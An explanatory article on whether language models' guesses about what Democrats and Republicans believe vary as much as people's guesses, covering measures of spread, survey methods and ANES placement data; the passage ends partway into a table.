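# Do language models' guesses about what political groups believe vary as much as people's guesses?

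## What is compared and how spread is measured

Surveys of political opinion usually ask people what they believe. Some also ask them to guess what others believe, such as where Republicans stand on health insurance or how many Democrats would ban handguns. Political scientists and social psychologists collect these guesses because misjudging the other side may affect how people treat it, and because researchers can check the guesses against what members of the group report about themselves.

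A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer both sorts of question. Its developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including plenty of discussion of what Democrats and Republicans want. Researchers now use such models as substitutes for survey respondents, usually under the name "silicon samples", and compare the models' answers with people's.

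Averages are the easiest thing to compare, but two sets of guesses can have the same average and different spreads. If people's guesses about where Republicans stand average 5 on a seven-point scale, everyone may have answered 5, or half may have answered 3 and half 7. A model can therefore match people's average guess without matching how much their guesses vary. Whether models' guesses vary as much as people's is a question about spread, which is harder to compare because the term can refer to at least three different things.

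### One survey item, three questions

The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, has an item on who should pay for medical care. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its wording. The scale runs from 1, for people who want a government insurance plan to cover all medical and hospital costs, to 7, for people who think individuals should pay through private insurance. The next question can take three forms.

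A self-report is an answer about the respondent's own view, given in response to a question like "Where would you place yourself?" A group prediction is a guess about a group's view, given in response to a question like "Where would you place the Republican Party?", and the person who makes it is a perceiver. A meta-perception is a guess about what members of another group think of one's own group, as when a Republican guesses where Democrats think Republicans stand. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tests models on all three levels and illustrates them by asking a Democrat whether they would support political violence, whether Republicans would, and whether Republicans would think that Democrats support it.

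The accuracy of each form is judged differently. A self-report is accurate unless the person lies or misreads the scale. A group prediction is checked against the group's self-reports, and the difference between the two is the perception gap. A meta-perception is checked against the other group's perceptions. For example, a Republican who guesses that Democrats put Republicans at 6 is right if Democrats do put them at 6, regardless of where Republicans actually stand.

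Respondents may also think of senators and a platform when asked about "the Republican Party", but of their neighbours when asked about "Republicans". Someone can place the party at 6 and its voters at 5 without contradicting herself, but a researcher who checks the 6 against voters' self-reports will record an error. The items also change over time. In 2024, according to the variable list from ANES (2026), respondents placed themselves and the two presidential candidates on the insurance scale, and placed the parties on a general liberal–conservative scale.

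### How a model comes to give an answer

The simplest method is to give the model the question and record the number it returns. The model computes a probability for each possible next word, in this case each digit from 1 to 7, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so asking again may produce a different digit. Jeoung and colleagues asked each of their six models every question twenty times.

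A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives an option the probability *p*, then at temperature *T* the software draws it with probability proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model gives 90% to the answer 7 and 10% to the answer 6. At a temperature of 1, the odds of a 7 are nine to one. At 2, they fall to the square root of that, three to one, so a quarter of the answers are 6s. Near zero, every answer is 7. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that on ordered scales a higher temperature also tends to pull the mean towards the middle, because it spreads probability along the whole scale. In the example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the mean from 6.9 to 6.75.

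The researcher can also give the model a persona, a description of the person it should answer as. The persona may be a bare label ("You are a Republican"), a list of age, race, education and income, or a life story. Kang and colleagues use life stories in the form of interview transcripts, which average about 2,500 tokens (the word-pieces that models process). A model with a persona is a simulated respondent when it gives a self-report and a simulated perceiver when it makes a group prediction.

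Two other common methods are to put the question to several different models and to ask a single model for the whole distribution at once (what percentage of Republicans would choose 1, what percentage 2, and so on). Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared asking for the distribution with using personas on 84 policy questions. The personas required twenty requests per question and group, compared with one for the distribution.

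These choices can be combined in many ways. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) combined nine models with various temperatures or reasoning settings, three amounts of personal detail and three ways of presenting the items. Cummins used each of the resulting 252 configurations to predict how 85 people answered two psychological scales, then scored whether it ranked the people correctly, reproduced the distribution of scores and recovered the correlation between the scales. Configurations that did well on one criterion often did badly on another, so a claim that a model matches people needs to specify the criterion and the set-up.

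### Three spreads

Actual spread is how much the real members of a group differ in their views. On the insurance item, it is the standard deviation (SD) of Republicans' self-reports. The SD is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average.

Perceived diversity is how much one person thinks the members of a group differ. A single placement on a scale can't measure it, because someone who places Republicans at 5 may picture them all close to 5 or spread across the whole scale. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans’ policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024) gave each participant twenty tokens per party and asked them to show where twenty Democrats and twenty Republicans would stand on an eleven-point scale. Each participant thus produced a distribution for each party, with its own mean and standard deviation.

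Spread between perceivers is how much people disagree about where the group stands. It is the standard deviation of their placements or, in the token task, of the means of their distributions.

| Spread | Measured among people | Corresponding quantity from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Actual spread | SD of Republicans' self-reports | SD of self-reports across many simulated Republicans |
| Perceived diversity | SD of the distribution one person draws for Republicans | SD of the distribution the model gives in one answer |
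| Spread between perceivers | SD of many people's group predictions | SD of group predictions across many personas |

A model can do well in one row and badly in the next. It might produce a wide and accurate distribution of Republicans' beliefs, but produce almost the same one whether its persona is a retired farmer in Kansas or a student in Boston. Its perceived diversity would be good, but its spread between perceivers would be close to zero.

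A second source of confusion is whether a model's guesses are compared with people's guesses or with what group members actually believe. Where people are wrong, a model can't match both. People tend to think the parties are more uniform than they are, so a model that captures the true diversity of Republicans' beliefs is accurate but unlike a typical person. Such a model would be useful for learning about Republicans but would fail as a substitute for survey respondents.

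The figures for the insurance item show how easily self-reports can be confused with guesses about a party. In the ANES data that Jeoung and colleagues used, Republicans' self-reports averaged 4.9, with a standard deviation of 1.88. People's placements of the Republican Party averaged 5.13, with a standard deviation of 1.58. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from the first ChatGPT generation, averaged 6.9, with a standard deviation of 0.31.

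People's average guess is nearly right, while the model's is two points too far towards private insurance. The three standard deviations measure different things. The 1.88 is the spread of actual positions, and the 1.58 is how much people's guesses differ from one another. There is no particular reason for these two to be equal, and both include some change over time because they come from a file that pools decades of interviews. The 0.31 is the variation across twenty runs of one model with no persona. Given their mean and standard deviation, those twenty answers must be eighteen 7s and two 6s.

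### Why many runs are not many people

Asking one model twenty times is like asking one person twenty times and wiping her memory in between. The spread of her answers would measure how firmly she holds her guess, not how far it differs from other people's. The twenty runs are therefore not equivalent to twenty respondents, even when a table lists the human and model standard deviations in adjacent rows.

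Brousse and Radpour (2026) encountered the problem in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, a study unrelated to politics. They asked 108 people to rate a person's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only", and ran Llama 3.3 70B on the same task twenty times per prompt at a temperature of 1. For the "only" sentences, people gave graded answers averaging 4.31 out of 5, while the model answered 5 on every run. On a subset of the items, the model's answers stayed highly stable at every temperature from 0 to 2. Temperature can only redistribute probability that the model already assigns, and here the model assigned nearly all of it to one number. Brousse and Radpour describe the variation across runs as "noise around a single fixed judgment", whereas variation across people comes from real differences between them.

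Results for political items are similar. On the insurance question, GPT-4 gave the same answer in all twenty runs for both parties. Jeoung and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on the ANES questions at several temperatures and computed the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It rose from 0 at temperature 0 to 0.11 at temperature 2. For an average answer around 5, 0.11 means a standard deviation of about half a point, a third of that among people on the insurance question. The answers' distance from the parties' real positions hardly changed. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), which used personas with GPT, Gemini and Grok models, likewise reports very stable distributions when the simulated samples were rerun at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0.

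Run-to-run variation is not always tiny, since GPT-3.5's placements of the Democrats on insurance had a standard deviation of 0.92, three times the figure for Republicans. But even if the model's spread matched people's exactly, that would prove little, because a researcher can raise or lower the model's spread by changing a setting, which is impossible with a population of voters. Running the model a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of its average and shrink the error bar almost to nothing, but it would add no information about how perceivers differ.

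Personas are a better source of variation, since the differences between them at least mirror differences between real people. Whether the model responds to those differences as people do has to be tested, and running the same persona repeatedly cannot supply what it leaves out about a person. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. Real people who share a profile still disagree a good deal, and repeated runs of the same persona produced 12% as much variation as there is among those people.

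Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, found that combining several models was only slightly more accurate than using the best one. They tested sixteen models, from small open models up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on predicting how a national population had answered each of 961 questions. A model is worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. The best single model was worth 23 respondents and the best combination was worth 25. If the models' errors had been unrelated, all sixteen together would have been worth 207. Adding a second model to a stronger one typically gave a 2.7% improvement, similar to the 1% to 3% from running one model twice.

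That result concerns errors about the public's answers, so it bears only indirectly on how much models disagree about Republicans. People also share many misconceptions. A more basic problem is that the researcher chose the sixteen models, so they are not a random sample from any population of perceivers, and the standard deviation across them would change with the next model release.

### Measuring a mismatch

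Once the right two sets of answers are side by side, three measures do most of the work.

The difference in means measures the distance between the centres of two sets of guesses. For GPT-3.5 and the human perceivers on insurance, it is 6.9 minus 5.13, or about 1.8 points.

The ratio of standard deviations is the standard deviation of the model's guesses divided by that of people's guesses. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and a ratio of 0.5 means the model's guesses are half as spread out as people's, whatever the length of the scale. Gong and colleagues subtract instead of dividing, which serves the same purpose when every question has the same range.

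On a scale with endpoints, the mean limits the spread. If answers on a scale from 1 to 7 average 6.9, none can lie far above the mean, and few can lie far below it without pulling it down. The largest possible variance is the distance from the mean to one end times the distance to the other, here 5.9 × 0.1 = 0.59, which gives a standard deviation of 0.77. A model whose guesses for Republicans average 6.9 therefore could not reach half of the human spread of 1.58, whatever personas it was given. Part of the apparent uniformity in its guesses results from how extreme their average is.

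Cohen's *d*, a common measure of group differences, combines centre and spread by dividing the difference between two means by their pooled standard deviation. A model can therefore closely match the difference found among people but still produce too large a *d* because its answers vary too little. One measure in Kang and colleagues' study is the gap between how willing Democrats think Republicans are to subvert democracy and how willing Republicans say their own party is. This gap was 0.445 among people and 0.460 for one persona method running on GPT-4o, but Cohen's *d* was 1.89 for people and 3.60 for the model. Dividing each gap by its *d* gives standard deviations of about 0.24 and 0.13, so the model's answers varied roughly half as much as people's, which made the effect look nearly twice as strong.

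The third measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares whole distributions. It also goes by "earth mover's distance", because one can picture each distribution as a pile of earth. The distance is the average number of scale points by which answers must move to turn one pile into the other. On a Likert scale (a row of ordered answer options) the calculation is short. For each point *k*, take the share of people who answered *k* or lower and the share of model answers at *k* or lower. Then add up the absolute differences. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) states it as

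W = Σ | F_people(k) − F_model(k) |

where F is the cumulative share.

If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, 20% at each point, and a model always answers 3, both means are 3 and the difference in means is zero. The people's cumulative shares are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the model's are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1.2. The earth-moving calculation gives the same result, because the fifth of answers at each end moves two points, the fifths at 2 and 4 move one point each, and the fifth at 3 does not move. Some researchers divide by the length of the scale, here 4, so that the maximum is 1, which turns 1.2 into 0.3.

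The Wasserstein distance detects the failure that the means didn't show, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong centre from a wrong spread. A model whose guesses had exactly the right spread but were all shifted by 1.2 points would also score 1.2. Gong and colleagues therefore report all three measures, since the means and standard deviations show which error caused a bad score.

### What happens when perceivers are pooled

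When many people have each drawn a distribution for Republicans, pooling all their tokens mixes perceived diversity with the spread between perceivers, as a little algebra shows. Comparing the pooled distribution with the real one, or with a pooled distribution from a model, therefore doesn't isolate perceived diversity.

Let perceiver *j* draw a distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let *M* be the mean of the whole heap (everyone uses the same number of tokens). The distance of any token *x* from *M* has two parts:

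x − M = (x − m) + (m − M)

Square this and average over the tokens of that one perceiver. The first part gives *s*², the variance that the perceiver drew. The second part gives (*m* − *M*)², the squared distance between this perceiver's mean and everyone's. The cross term vanishes, because the deviations of a perceiver's tokens from their own mean add up to zero. Now average over all perceivers:

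pooled variance = average variance within perceivers + variance between perceivers' means

Suppose each person draws a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the means of these distributions have a standard deviation of 2.0 across people. The pooled variance is 1.96 + 4.00 = 5.96, so the pooled standard deviation is about 2.4. A model run under many personas also draws distributions with a standard deviation of 1.4, but their means have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Its pooled variance is 1.96 + 0.09 = 2.05, so its pooled standard deviation is about 1.4.

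The pooled spread is 2.4 for people and 1.4 for the model's personas, even though each person and each persona describes Republicans as equally spread out. The pooled figures differ because only the people disagree with each other about where Republicans stand. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the model describes Republicans as more alike than people do.

Pooling can also hide a difference between the model and people. Suppose a model draws a distribution with a standard deviation of 2.4 every time, with means that again vary by 0.3. Its pooled standard deviation is about 2.4, which matches the pooled human distribution almost perfectly, although no single person drew a distribution that wide. And if the real standard deviation among Republicans is 2.4, the pooled human distribution looks accurate even though each person who contributed to it badly underestimated the party's diversity.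 Dias and colleagues warn that their averaged distributions look fairly realistic because individual errors cancel out, so they judge accuracy from each participant's own standard deviation.

### How close is close enough

If a pollster interviews 85 people on Monday and another 85 on Tuesday, the two distributions will differ by chance. Because a Wasserstein distance cannot be negative, these chance differences push it above zero, so even a flawless model would score above zero against a finite sample. A distance of 0.07 therefore means little without knowing the distance between two samples of people.

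The usual remedy is a split-half comparison. The researcher randomly divides the human respondents into two halves and measures the distance between them, which is called the noise floor. For example, if the halves lie 0.05 apart on one question and a model lies 0.19 from the people, the model's distance is almost four times the floor. If the halves lie 0.03 apart on another question and the model lies 0.07 from the people, its distance is a little over twice the floor, so the model does considerably better on that question than a comparison with zero might suggest.

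Comparing two halves of a sample sets a lenient floor for a model's error, because half-samples are noisier than the full sample. For a mean, two halves typically differ by about twice as much as the full sample differs from the truth. Resampling avoids this problem. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) describes drawing 100 new samples from the human answers, measuring how far each lies from the original, and using the average as the best score a model could be expected to reach. That average was roughly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a blind guess that spreads answers evenly scored about 0.2. A model at 0.15 would therefore be only halfway between guessing blindly and the limit of the data, even though 0.15 looks nearly perfect on the full scale.

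Bang and colleagues also correct for sampling error. A poll of 100 people on a question that splits 60 to 40 misses the true share by about 4.9 percentage points (root mean square), so a model that gave the true share exactly would seem to be off by that much. Before scoring a model against their weekly polls, where some subgroups are small, they subtract the squared error expected from sampling alone. Without that step, a model would look worst for the smallest groups partly because the pollster interviewed so few of their members.

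## How survey respondents picture the parties' supporters

Most surveys of people's guesses about Republicans ask for a single number, the position of the average or typical Republican. Participants in *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025), for instance, used a slider from 0 to 100 to estimate how much a typical member of the other party would support political violence and undemocratic practices. On average, they guessed too high on every question.

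The token task that Dias and colleagues designed measures both where people think a party's average lies and how varied they think its members are. They ran five studies with 9,405 American adults between June 2022 and October 2023. The first study's 2,069 participants matched the adult population on age, gender, education, region and race. The other four studies used convenience samples from online panels.

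Most participants considered abortion, border control or gun control. On the abortion scale, 0 meant the law should never forbid abortion and 10 meant the law should never permit it. The border scale ran from no restrictions to a border closed to immigrants, and the gun scale from repealing the Second Amendment to no restrictions on ownership. Participants placed themselves first. They then distributed twenty tokens for each party, or for only the opposing party in two of the studies. Some randomly chosen groups instead gave a single number for the party.

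### Do people understand the task?

Someone might draw a narrow distribution because she thinks Republicans are all alike, or because she doesn't understand what the tokens are for. To check, Dias and colleagues asked some participants about groups whose spread is fairly obvious. Participants drew narrow distributions at opposite ends of the scale for die-hard Red Sox and Yankees fans judging which baseball team is better, with standard deviations of about 0.6. They drew wide distributions around the middle for Americans and Canadians choosing between blue and pink, with standard deviations above 3. So people can draw a wide distribution when they think a group is divided.

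Participants in the first study also took a three-question numeracy test, including a question on how many heads to expect in 1,000 coin flips. The top scorers were no better than the bottom scorers at judging how much the views of a party's supporters vary, although their estimates of the average view were about half a point closer to the truth.

People may also knowingly draw the other side as more uniform than they think it is, to make it look bad. In the second study, some participants were told that a more accurate distribution would improve their chance of winning $100. This incentive didn't change the standard deviations of the distributions they drew, but it made some averages less extreme, by as much as 1.78 points when Republicans placed their own party on border control.

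This check is a little weaker because the software failed to save some of the paid answers from the first 960 participants, according to the appendix to Dias and colleagues. Among the 927 who came later, payment had less effect on the averages and led Republicans to draw their own party as somewhat more diverse on abortion.

### Narrow pictures with reasonable averages

Dias and colleagues compared the distributions from the first study with the same participants' self-reports. Democrats underestimated the standard deviation of Republicans' views by 1.46 points, and Republicans underestimated that of Democrats' views by 1.59. In both cases, the true standard deviation was more than twice that of the distributions participants drew. Participants underestimated the spread within their own party nearly as much, by 1.37 points for Democrats and 1.55 for Republicans, so unfamiliarity with the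 other party can't be the main reason for the errors.

The average guesses were much more accurate. Democrats' guesses about Republicans were off by an average of 0.07 points and Republicans' guesses about Democrats by 0.02, and neither error was distinguishable from zero. The only detectable bias was that Republicans thought other Republicans were about a quarter of a point more extreme than they are. *Partisans Overestimate Their Side’s Intolerance* found that error in both parties, across four studies with 7,082 people.

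Individual errors were large, but the biases were small because people overestimated and underestimated about equally often. Differences in numeracy seem to explain some of these errors. Compared with the lowest scorers on numeracy, the highest scorers put Democrats 0.85 points further left and Republicans 1.22 points further right, so they saw a gap between the parties about two points wider. If the average estimate of the gap was accurate, the most numerate participants probably overestimated it and the least numerate underestimated it.

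### Why the pooled picture looks accurate

Dias and colleagues say their pooled distributions look realistic because of the "miracle of aggregation", the tendency of unrelated errors to cancel out. That explains the average, but it's less obvious why pooling should correct the spread, since most people get the spread wrong in the same direction.

The variance split from the previous section explains this. People leave out much of the disagreement among Republicans, but they also disagree with each other about where Republicans stand, and pooling their guesses adds this second disagreement to the total variance.

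The regression tables in the appendix allow a rough calculation. After adjusting for the issue and for participants' characteristics, the centres of their distributions still had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which is a variance of 5.3. An error of about 1.5 points, combined with a true value more than twice the perceived one, implies that the average picture had a standard deviation below 1.5. Suppose it was 1.3, and the true figure 2.8. Some people drew much wider pictures than others, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 around that average, so the average variance inside a picture was 1.3² + 0.95², or 2.6. Then

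pooled variance = 2.6 + 5.3 = 7.9

and the pooled standard deviation is 2.8, the same as the assumed truth.

Such a close match was not guaranteed. The pooled picture would have been too narrow if people had agreed more about where Republicans stand, and too wide if they had agreed less. A plausible explanation is that each person may picture the party from a few similar Republicans they know or have seen on television. Each person's examples vary less than the party does, but different people have different examples, which together cover most of the party.

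### The older finding that people exaggerate the gap

The near-unbiased averages contradict a long line of research. In *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States*, Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues (2015) used more than thirty years of ANES interviews in which people placed themselves and both parties on seven-point scales for ten issues, including health insurance, defence spending and the role of women. For each issue, they compared the gap people saw between the parties with the gap between the average self-identified Democrat and Republican. People overestimated the gap on all ten. Both the real and the perceived gap nearly doubled between 1968 and 2008, so the exaggeration stayed about the same.

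Westfall and colleagues report that the perceived gap between the parties' supporters is often twice the actual one, measured in Cohen's *d*. Part of that difference may come from how *d* is calculated. On the usual formula, the actual gap is divided by how much party members' own views vary, while the perceived gap is divided by how much respondents' estimates of those views vary. If the estimates vary less than the views, the perceived gap gets a larger *d* even when the distance is the same. Westfall and colleagues also excluded the 4.9% of respondents who mostly put the parties the wrong way round, which raises the average perceived gap. Still, even people with moderate views and the weakest party ties exaggerated the distance, so neither choice is likely to explain the whole result.

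The size of the exaggeration depended on who was guessing. Independents saw the parties as closest together. Partisans placed the opposing party much closer to the extreme than Independents did, and their own party slightly closer. People who were more strongly attached to a party saw a larger gap, as did people with more extreme views. The same person also saw a larger gap on issues where her own view was more extreme, so a general habit of choosing the ends of scales can't fully explain the pattern. A model answering under different personas ought to reproduce these patterns.

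### How the question changes the answer

ANES questions refer to "the Democratic Party", which might make people think of politicians. Westfall and colleagues tested this with 270 people and four wordings. The perceived gap was 1.86 points when the wording named the Democratic and Republican parties and 1.74 when it referred to people who identify with each party, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 1.46 for party officials, so picturing officials would have made the gap look smaller.

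This doesn't show that people were picturing ordinary voters. According to Druckman, Klar and colleagues, in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, both "Democrats" and "Republican Party" bring to mind politically engaged ideologues. If both labels call up the same stereotype, switching between them won't change respondents' answers much.

The format of the question seems to matter more. In their second study, Dias and colleagues randomly assigned people either to draw distributions or to give a single number for where most members of each party stand. The table shows the resulting distance between the parties, in points on the eleven-point scale.

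| Issue | Actual gap | Gap from drawn distributions | Gap from single numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 3.61 | 4.92 | 6.31 |
| Border control | 3.03 | 4.78 | 5.74 |
| Abortion | 3.73 | 5.24 | 6.41 |

When respondents gave a single number, they overstated the gap between the parties' supporters by about 2.7 points on every issue. When they drew a distribution, the error was a third to a half smaller, but they still overstated the gap by 1.3 to 1.8 points.

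The remaining exaggeration fits poorly with the claim that people judge the averages without bias. That claim rests on the first study's demographically matched sample, while the figures in the table come from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers were better educated (61% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 38% of the matched sample), and the more numerate participants in the matched sample also saw a wider gap. So the format probably explains part of the conflict with Westfall and colleagues, and the choice of participants may explain some of the rest.

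Dias and colleagues suggest that people answer these questions by recalling examples of Democrats or Republicans, and that extreme ones come to mind first. Participants tended to place extreme tokens early, which fits this account. Someone asked for only one number may stop at the first example she thinks of.

Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, tried to separate the effect of a question's format from the effect of the effort it demands. They asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to do two tasks in random order: place their average constituent on a left–right scale, and show the whole distribution of constituents with twenty tokens. The single numbers were on average 0.67 points too far right, compared with 0.19 for the means of the distributions. Drawing the distribution first reduced the error in the single numbers by about two-thirds of that difference. Most of the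 gain therefore seems to come from thinking harder, and the rest from not having to summarise a varied electorate in one number. The early tokens also leaned towards the politician's own position, but this bias had almost disappeared by the fifteenth token.

### Guessing percentages

The best-known figures on the subject come from *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), a report from the non-profit More in Common that used a different format. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,100 American adults for the report in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with seven statements put to their own party, then guessed what percentage of the other party's voters agreed with the seven put to them.

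On average, people thought 55% of their political opponents held extreme views, when about 30% did. Democrats estimated 53% for Republicans (the actual figure was 34%), and Republicans estimated 56% for Democrats (the actual figure was 29%). These numbers don't show which party is more accurate, because each party responded to a different set of statements.

More in Common called a view "extreme" if the other side would consider it extreme, and it says that different statements would probably have produced different gaps. The gaps in its results do vary by statement. Democrats guessed that 52% of Republicans think properly controlled immigration can be good for America, when 85% do. But their guesses were within two percentage points for the share of Republicans who consider Donald Trump a flawed person (47%, against an actual 48%) and the share who think people are right to worry about the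 effects of climate change (44%, against 46%).

Democrats' average guesses all fell between 41% and 52%, while the true figures ranged from 46% to 85%. Uncertainty could explain only some of the errors in people's guesses. People who are unsure of a percentage often stay near the middle, which would produce large errors wherever real agreement is high, even without a hostile stereotype. But Progressive Activists, the most left-wing group in the survey, guessed between 26% and 40%, well below the middle. Yudkin and colleagues also found that the most politically disengaged people, who had the least education, were the most accurate.

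Percentages have a further drawback here. They tie the spread of a party's views to the centre, because they record only which side of a line people are on, not how far from it they stand. Someone who says that 52% of Republicans agree with a statement is describing a party split almost evenly. If the true figure is 85%, she has made the party look more divided than it is, the reverse of what Dias and colleagues found with tokens. More in Common still counts her answer, correctly, as an exaggeration of Republican extremism.

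Other research finds that errors depend on the subject. Parker reported in *The Atlantic* that the gaps recur only on a particular kind of issue and that people judge the other side more accurately on many standard policy questions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 partisans guessed how a typical opponent would answer six questions about green consumption. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats by 0.24.

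### Perceived diversity and hostility

People who see the other party as more varied also tend to be friendlier towards it. Dias and colleagues combined their five studies and related the distribution each person drew to three attitudes: warmth towards the other party, comfort with its members as friends, neighbours or in-laws, and belief that most of them would support violating democratic norms. The violations were ignoring court rulings, closing polling stations in the other side's towns and using violence to block laws.

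The researchers adjusted for respondents' demographics, own views, strength of party identity and perception of how extreme the average opponent was. Respondents whose picture of opponents was one standard deviation wider reported, on average, 0.14 standard deviations more warmth, 0.15 more comfort and 0.16 less expectation of norm violations. Those who saw the average opponent as one standard deviation more extreme reported 0.17 less warmth, 0.10 less comfort and 0.19 more expectation of violations. These associations are modest, but they suggest that surveys recording only the perceived average leave out about half of the relevant information.

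The results are correlational. Seeing opponents as a bloc may make people dislike them, but people who already dislike the other party may also pay less attention to differences among its members, and having friends on the other side could affect both. In a talk abstract for an earlier version of the work, Lelkes reported that correcting people's beliefs about diversity within the parties reduced animosity and perceived threat, but the published article does not include this causal claim.

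In a related experiment, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that people felt less animosity after talking to a chatbot that posed as an opponent who agreed with them or an ally who disagreed, but the effect had disappeared a month later. The experiment changed what participants encountered and did not specifically target how diverse they thought the party was.

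### What a model should be compared with

These results give a researcher three possible targets for a model, and success on one can mean failure on another.

To match one person's picture of the parties, the model should give each party less than half its true standard deviation, around a centre that may be some distance from the true one.

An accurate model would fail that test but would match the pooled human picture, which is close to reality. A group of simulated respondents would also match the pooled picture if each guessed a narrow range of views and those ranges were centered in different places. Of the two, only the simulated group would resemble a sample of people. If the goal is to match reality, the right comparison is with what party members report about themselves, not with other people's guesses about them.

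The question format also has to be the same for models and people. A model's single-number guesses should be compared with people's single-number guesses, because respondents in the second study placed the parties 1.0 to 1.4 points further apart when they gave single numbers than when they drew distributions.

Personas are also limited by how little such facts explain people's guesses. In the first study, the issue, together with a participant's party, own position, age, gender, race, education and numeracy, explained only 13% of the variance in where people centred the Democrats and 9% for the Republicans. If a model used these facts exactly as the regression does and always gave the same answer to personas who shared them, the standard deviation of its guesses would be about a third of the human figure, since the ratio is the square root of those shares. Most of the disagreement among people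 would be missing even if the model made no mistakes of its own. Some of that disagreement is presumably noise from people who guessed carelessly or would answer differently a week later, and a model needn't reproduce it to be useful. Measuring this noise would require giving the same people the same task twice.

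## Models and survey respondents placing the two American parties

When survey respondents place each party with a single number, they usually put the two too far apart. Jeoung and colleagues tested whether language models do the same, and whether they go further than people. They gave the party-placement versions of ten ANES items, including the health insurance question, to six models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini Pro from Google, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, and Qwen2.5 from Alibaba. All six date from 2023 or 2024. Three have a publicly known size: the Llama 3 version has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 have about 70 billion each.

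The human answers come from the ANES file that pools interviews from 1948 to 2020. Jeoung and colleagues kept people who identify with or lean towards a party and left out Independents. The number of respondents ranges from about 7,000 on the rights of accused criminals to nearly 40,000 on government aid to Black Americans.

### Item by item

The table gives average placements, with Democrats first and Republicans second. Higher numbers mean more conservative answers. Nine items use a seven-point scale, and the abortion item uses a four-point scale.

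| Item | Self-reports | People's guesses | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's role | 2.56 / 2.83 | 2.95 / 3.74 | 1.00 / 2.85 | 1.00 / 3.60 |
| Urban unrest | 3.15 / 3.80 | 3.13 / 4.17 | 2.00 / 5.00 | 2.47 / 4.88 |
| Rights of the accused | 4.07 / 4.56 | 3.37 / 4.09 | 2.45 / 5.00 | 3.20 / 6.25 |
| Liberal–conservative | 3.46 / 5.11 | 2.95 / 5.19 | 2.00 / 6.00 | 2.42 / 6.00 |
| Jobs and living standards | 3.66 / 5.11 | 3.13 / 5.01 | 2.05 / 5.95 | 2.00 / 6.85 |
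| Government services | 3.14 / 4.69 | 2.92 / 4.86 | 2.00 / 6.00 | 2.15 / 6.85 |
| Health insurance | 3.10 / 4.90 | 2.88 / 5.13 | 2.00 / 6.00 | 2.30 / 6.90 |
| Defence spending | 3.68 / 4.69 | 3.63 / 5.12 | 3.00 / 6.05 | 4.10 / 6.70 |
| Aid to Black Americans | 3.80 / 5.09 | 3.19 / 4.52 | 2.00 / 5.10 | 1.75 / 6.63 |
| Abortion (four points) | 1.86 / 2.36 | 1.58 / 3.05 | 1.00 / 3.45 | 2.15 / 3.00 |

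On the nine seven-point items, people's average guess missed the Republicans' self-reported mean by 0.37 points and the Democrats' by 0.36. GPT-4 missed by 0.80 and 1.35, and GPT-3.5 by 1.54 and 1.12.

People's errors also went in both directions. People put Republicans about half a point too far left on aid to Black Americans and on the rights of the accused. GPT-4 put Democrats too far left on every item and never put Republicans to the left of their self-reports. It placed Republicans almost exactly right on women's role and on aid to Black Americans, where people made much larger errors, but it put Democrats 1.56 and 1.80 points too far left on those two items.

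The real gap between the two parties' supporters averages 1.13 points over the nine items. People's estimates put it at 1.52 points and GPT-4's at 3.27, so GPT-4 overestimates the gap by more than five times as much as people do.

### The kernel of truth

Some stereotypes exaggerate a real difference, and psychologists call the real part the "kernel of truth". To measure the exaggeration, Jeoung and colleagues borrow a formula that Bordalo and three other economists published in 2016:

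predicted mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean

Suppose Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3, and someone guesses 5.6 for Republicans. Then 5.6 = 5(1 + γ) − 3γ = 5 + 2γ, so γ = 0.3. γ is the error as a fraction of the real gap. A γ of zero means the guess is accurate, and a negative γ means the guess understates the difference between the groups. If the two groups have the same mean, the formula predicts no exaggeration, whatever γ is.

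For the Democrats, the same γ gives 3(1.3) − 5(0.3) = 2.4. The guessed gap is then 3.2, compared with a real gap of 2. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives the general rule:

guessed gap = (1 + 2γ) × real gap

The published γ for the election items averages 0.44 for people and is higher for every model. The last column of the table below shows the average guessed gap on the seven-point items divided by the average real gap. Jeoung and colleagues published item-by-item placements for only four of the models.

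| | γ, election items | γ, moral questionnaire | Guessed gap ÷ real gap |
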